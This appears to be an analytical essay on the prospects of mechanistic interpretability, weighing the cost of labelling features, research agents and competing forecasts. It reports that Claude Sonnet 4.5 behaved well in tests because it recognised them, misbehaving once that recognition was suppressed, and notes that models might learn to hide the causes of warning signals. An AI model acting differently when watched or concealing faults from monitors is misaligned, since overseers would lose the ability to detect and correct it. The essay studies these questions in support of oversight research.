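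Even the rate of progress on one system is hard to project. In 2016, biologists had no idea what 65 of the minimal cell's genes did, and 50 to 60 still lack a predicted function. At that rate, about one gene a year, the rest would take another half-century. But Mushegian and colleagues found clues to the functions of 16 genes in a single paper, partly by using predicted protein shapes, so a better tool can change the rate suddenly.

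The years biologists took also include long waits for equipment. The worm's wiring diagram appeared 37 years before anyone measured how signals pass between most pairs of neurons in its head. With a language model, researchers can start on the equivalent measurements the day they get the weights. So the number of years probably doesn't carry over to networks, but the order of events might, since in biology the list of parts usually came early and the explanation of how they work together came much later, if at all.

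### Counting the hours

Spending an hour on each of the 30 million features used to describe Claude 3.5 Haiku would take 15,000 person-years, compared with half a person-year for the units in InceptionV1's early vision.

In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Olah suggested that people might spend a great deal of human labour auditing networks if the stakes were high enough. Fifteen thousand people could conceivably spend a year examining 30 million features at an hour each, but those features may be only a small part of what a model contains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Examining a billion at the same rate would take 500,000 person-years.

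An hour per feature is also only enough time to label each one. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and any pair might interact on some prompt. In 2021, Olah estimated that the largest circuit he and his colleagues had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

### Automatic labels

Language models now do most of the labelling. If one label took ten seconds and 1,000 copies of the labelling model ran at once, 30 million features would take three and a half days. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that labels are usually tested on whether they predict when the feature is active. A label can pass this test by describing something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to, and then fail on different text.

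They are more worried about a newer tool from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, which does without a dictionary of features and describes a model's activity in ordinary English. It uses two adapted copies of the model:

1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activity from one layer and writes a short description of it.
2. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activity.
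3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The reconstructions reached an explained variance of about 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. Šekrst and Geld argue that this shows only that a description identifies the activity, which a false description could also do. If the verbaliser writes "the model suspects a test" whenever a prompt looks like an exam question, the reconstructor can learn which activity goes with that sentence and reproduce that activity accurately, whether or not the model suspects anything.

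Anthropic's researchers checked their findings by other methods. For example, when they edited test prompts to make them more realistic, the descriptions mentioned tests less often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would also happen if the activity only reflected how artificial a prompt looked. The tool has nevertheless led researchers to a real fault in training data. Its descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, and they then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

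### Research agents

An agent is a language model that can run experiments and use the results to decide what to do next. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. For each concept, an agent had to find the best match among 131,072 features of the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The table compares the best score on each measure with the score of features chosen by experts.

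| What the score measures | Best agent | Experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds to the concept, compared with the rest of the dictionary | 75 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from other texts, including similar ones | 93 | 99 |
| How far adding the feature to the model's activity moves its output towards the concept | 31 | 58 |

A different agent came first on each measure. Only the last measure, steering, tests cause and effect. Another language model rated the output's relevance to the concept from 0 to 4, and the best agent's features raised the rating by about 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the experts'. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Their tool showed only how active each feature was, so they apparently couldn't try steering before they chose, and some of the experts' features came from a public list of ones already used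 for steering. Agents built on generally stronger models tended to do better, so the gap may well shrink.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to explanation. They gave agents 84 small circuits from InterpBench, with an average of about two parts each, whose workings are known, and told the agents where the parts were. The best agent put 79% of the parts into the right one of five categories, while always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The best score for identifying what a whole circuit did was 83%, but no agent's descriptions of the parts averaged above 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but then failed to test them properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run.

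Tests on published circuits can overstate an agent's ability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six such circuits with those of the original researchers, and the agent appeared competitive. But the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite at least one of the circuits from memory. When Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results for that circuit, the agent's accuracy fell substantially only once more than 70% of each result was noise. This drop shows that the agent used the evidence, though it may not have needed much of it.

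The human answers were not always reliable either. One paper had described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a sample of 150 texts the head gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time.

Someone also has to check what agents write. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) gives an example in which an automatic checker caught a write-up claiming strong support for a circuit that performed worse than random. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent for explaining features but describes systematic audits of whole feature libraries as currently impractical.

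If agents become as good as experts at labelling, researchers would be roughly where biologists were with the worm, able to name every part. Correct labels for the "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" features, for example, would not have shown whether Claude works out the state first or remembers the answer. Researchers have to trace how the features affect one another to find that out, and Šekrst and Geld note that this still takes a lot of human effort for each prompt.

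### Amodei's dates

Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Part of his optimism came from an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

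The 2026 measurements make the 2027 goal look very ambitious, though they don't test it directly, because the agents were looking for known features and explaining small circuits. Anthropic released at least nine Claude models in the 17 months after the essay, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5, or about one every two months. At that pace, it would release some 30 to 60 models in Amodei's five to ten years. Research also tends to lag behind new models. Tan and colleagues used Opus 5 as one of their agents, but the model it was investigating dates from 2024.

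### The case against reverse engineering

A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that people should plan as if mechanistic interpretability will not succeed. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule.

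They also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be at least a billion times shorter than the model, and it would leave out many of the unusual cases in which models are most likely to fail.

The comparison of sizes is weaker than it looks, because understanding a model doesn't require a single paragraph that covers all of it. People understand an operating system by reading the part that matters to them. The point about unusual cases is much harder to answer, since a researcher who has read one part of a model doesn't know what the rest might do.

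Hendrycks and Hiscott list more disappointing results. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the parts they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That goes too far, because *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several cases in which interpretability led to better models, including a 2013 image classifier that was the best of its time. But engineers can use a partial finding to improve a model that no one has fully explained.

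Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* predicts that researchers will have the tools they need before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress with today's models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

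The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activity on a prompt like "you're in a test" with its activity on one like "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity as it ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda stresses that the method needed only one pair of prompts and used nothing from years of work on complete reverse engineering. Sparse autoencoders did no better than subtraction.

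Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These were good at suggesting things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods were better for finding a concept researchers had already chosen. The team now tries to find out within about two weeks whether an approach is working, so it can finish several attempts between one model and the next. The disadvantage is that subtracting a direction doesn't explain how a model recognises a test, so nobody can be sure it will work on the model's successor.

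*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows that the ambitious approach could succeed with more time, and supports some researchers continuing with it. In the comments, one critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that when interpretability has to compete with less resource-intensive methods on a fixed task, work survives because it scored well, and that may not be the work that produced understanding.

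### The ambitious aim

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

He also sees fast progress. In 2022, researchers proposed a circuit for how GPT-2 predicts names. It contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, and a person can often understand the result in a day.

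However, this works only in models that the team trains from scratch to have few connections. Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise. He gives no date for full understanding, and thinks the next step could be an understandable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. Amodei expects a large model to contain millions of circuits. If each circuit took one person a day, every million would take 4,000 person-years at 250 working days a year, so this plan also depends on automation.

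One commenter doubted that the goal is attainable even for a single narrow question. To be certain of the answer, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes it, and self-repair makes this hard in practice as well as in theory. Another commenter defended Gao by arguing that there is a limit to what pragmatic methods can achieve. If developers train a model until a warning signal disappears, they may only teach it to hide whatever caused the signal. This commenter called an approach promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about 60 models in that time.

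### Complete understanding, or enough for one purpose

These forecasts partly concern different goals. In his 2021 interview, Olah started with the goal of completely understanding a powerful AI system, then described two less ambitious ones: understanding one aspect of a model, such as whether it is currently manipulating someone, or catching some of its problems some of the time.

The genetic code, the minimal cell and the worm are the closest precedents for complete understanding. Biologists could list every part of all three, but they fully understood only the code. Its parts don't depend on one another the way genes, neurons and a network's features do.

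The record is better for single functions of a nervous system. Researchers have traced direction selectivity in the retina down to the synapse. A simple model of the fly's brain predicted most of the tested effects on feeding in the same year that the connectome came out. In both cases, though, researchers could easily tell whether a prediction was right, for example by seeing whether a fly extended its proboscis. It is much harder to check whether a trained network is manipulating someone.

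Catching some problems requires even less understanding. Olds and Milner found places in a rat's brain where an electric current acted as a reward, three decades before anyone published a wiring diagram of even a worm's nervous system. But a check that catches most problems can still miss some. If it has an 80% chance of finding any given fault, and a model has ten independent faults, it will find eight on average, which would satisfy Anthropic's goal for 2027. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Developers could use such a check to decide whether a model needs more work. To be confident that no faults remain, they would need something much closer to the complete understanding that biologists achieved for a system with 64 parts.
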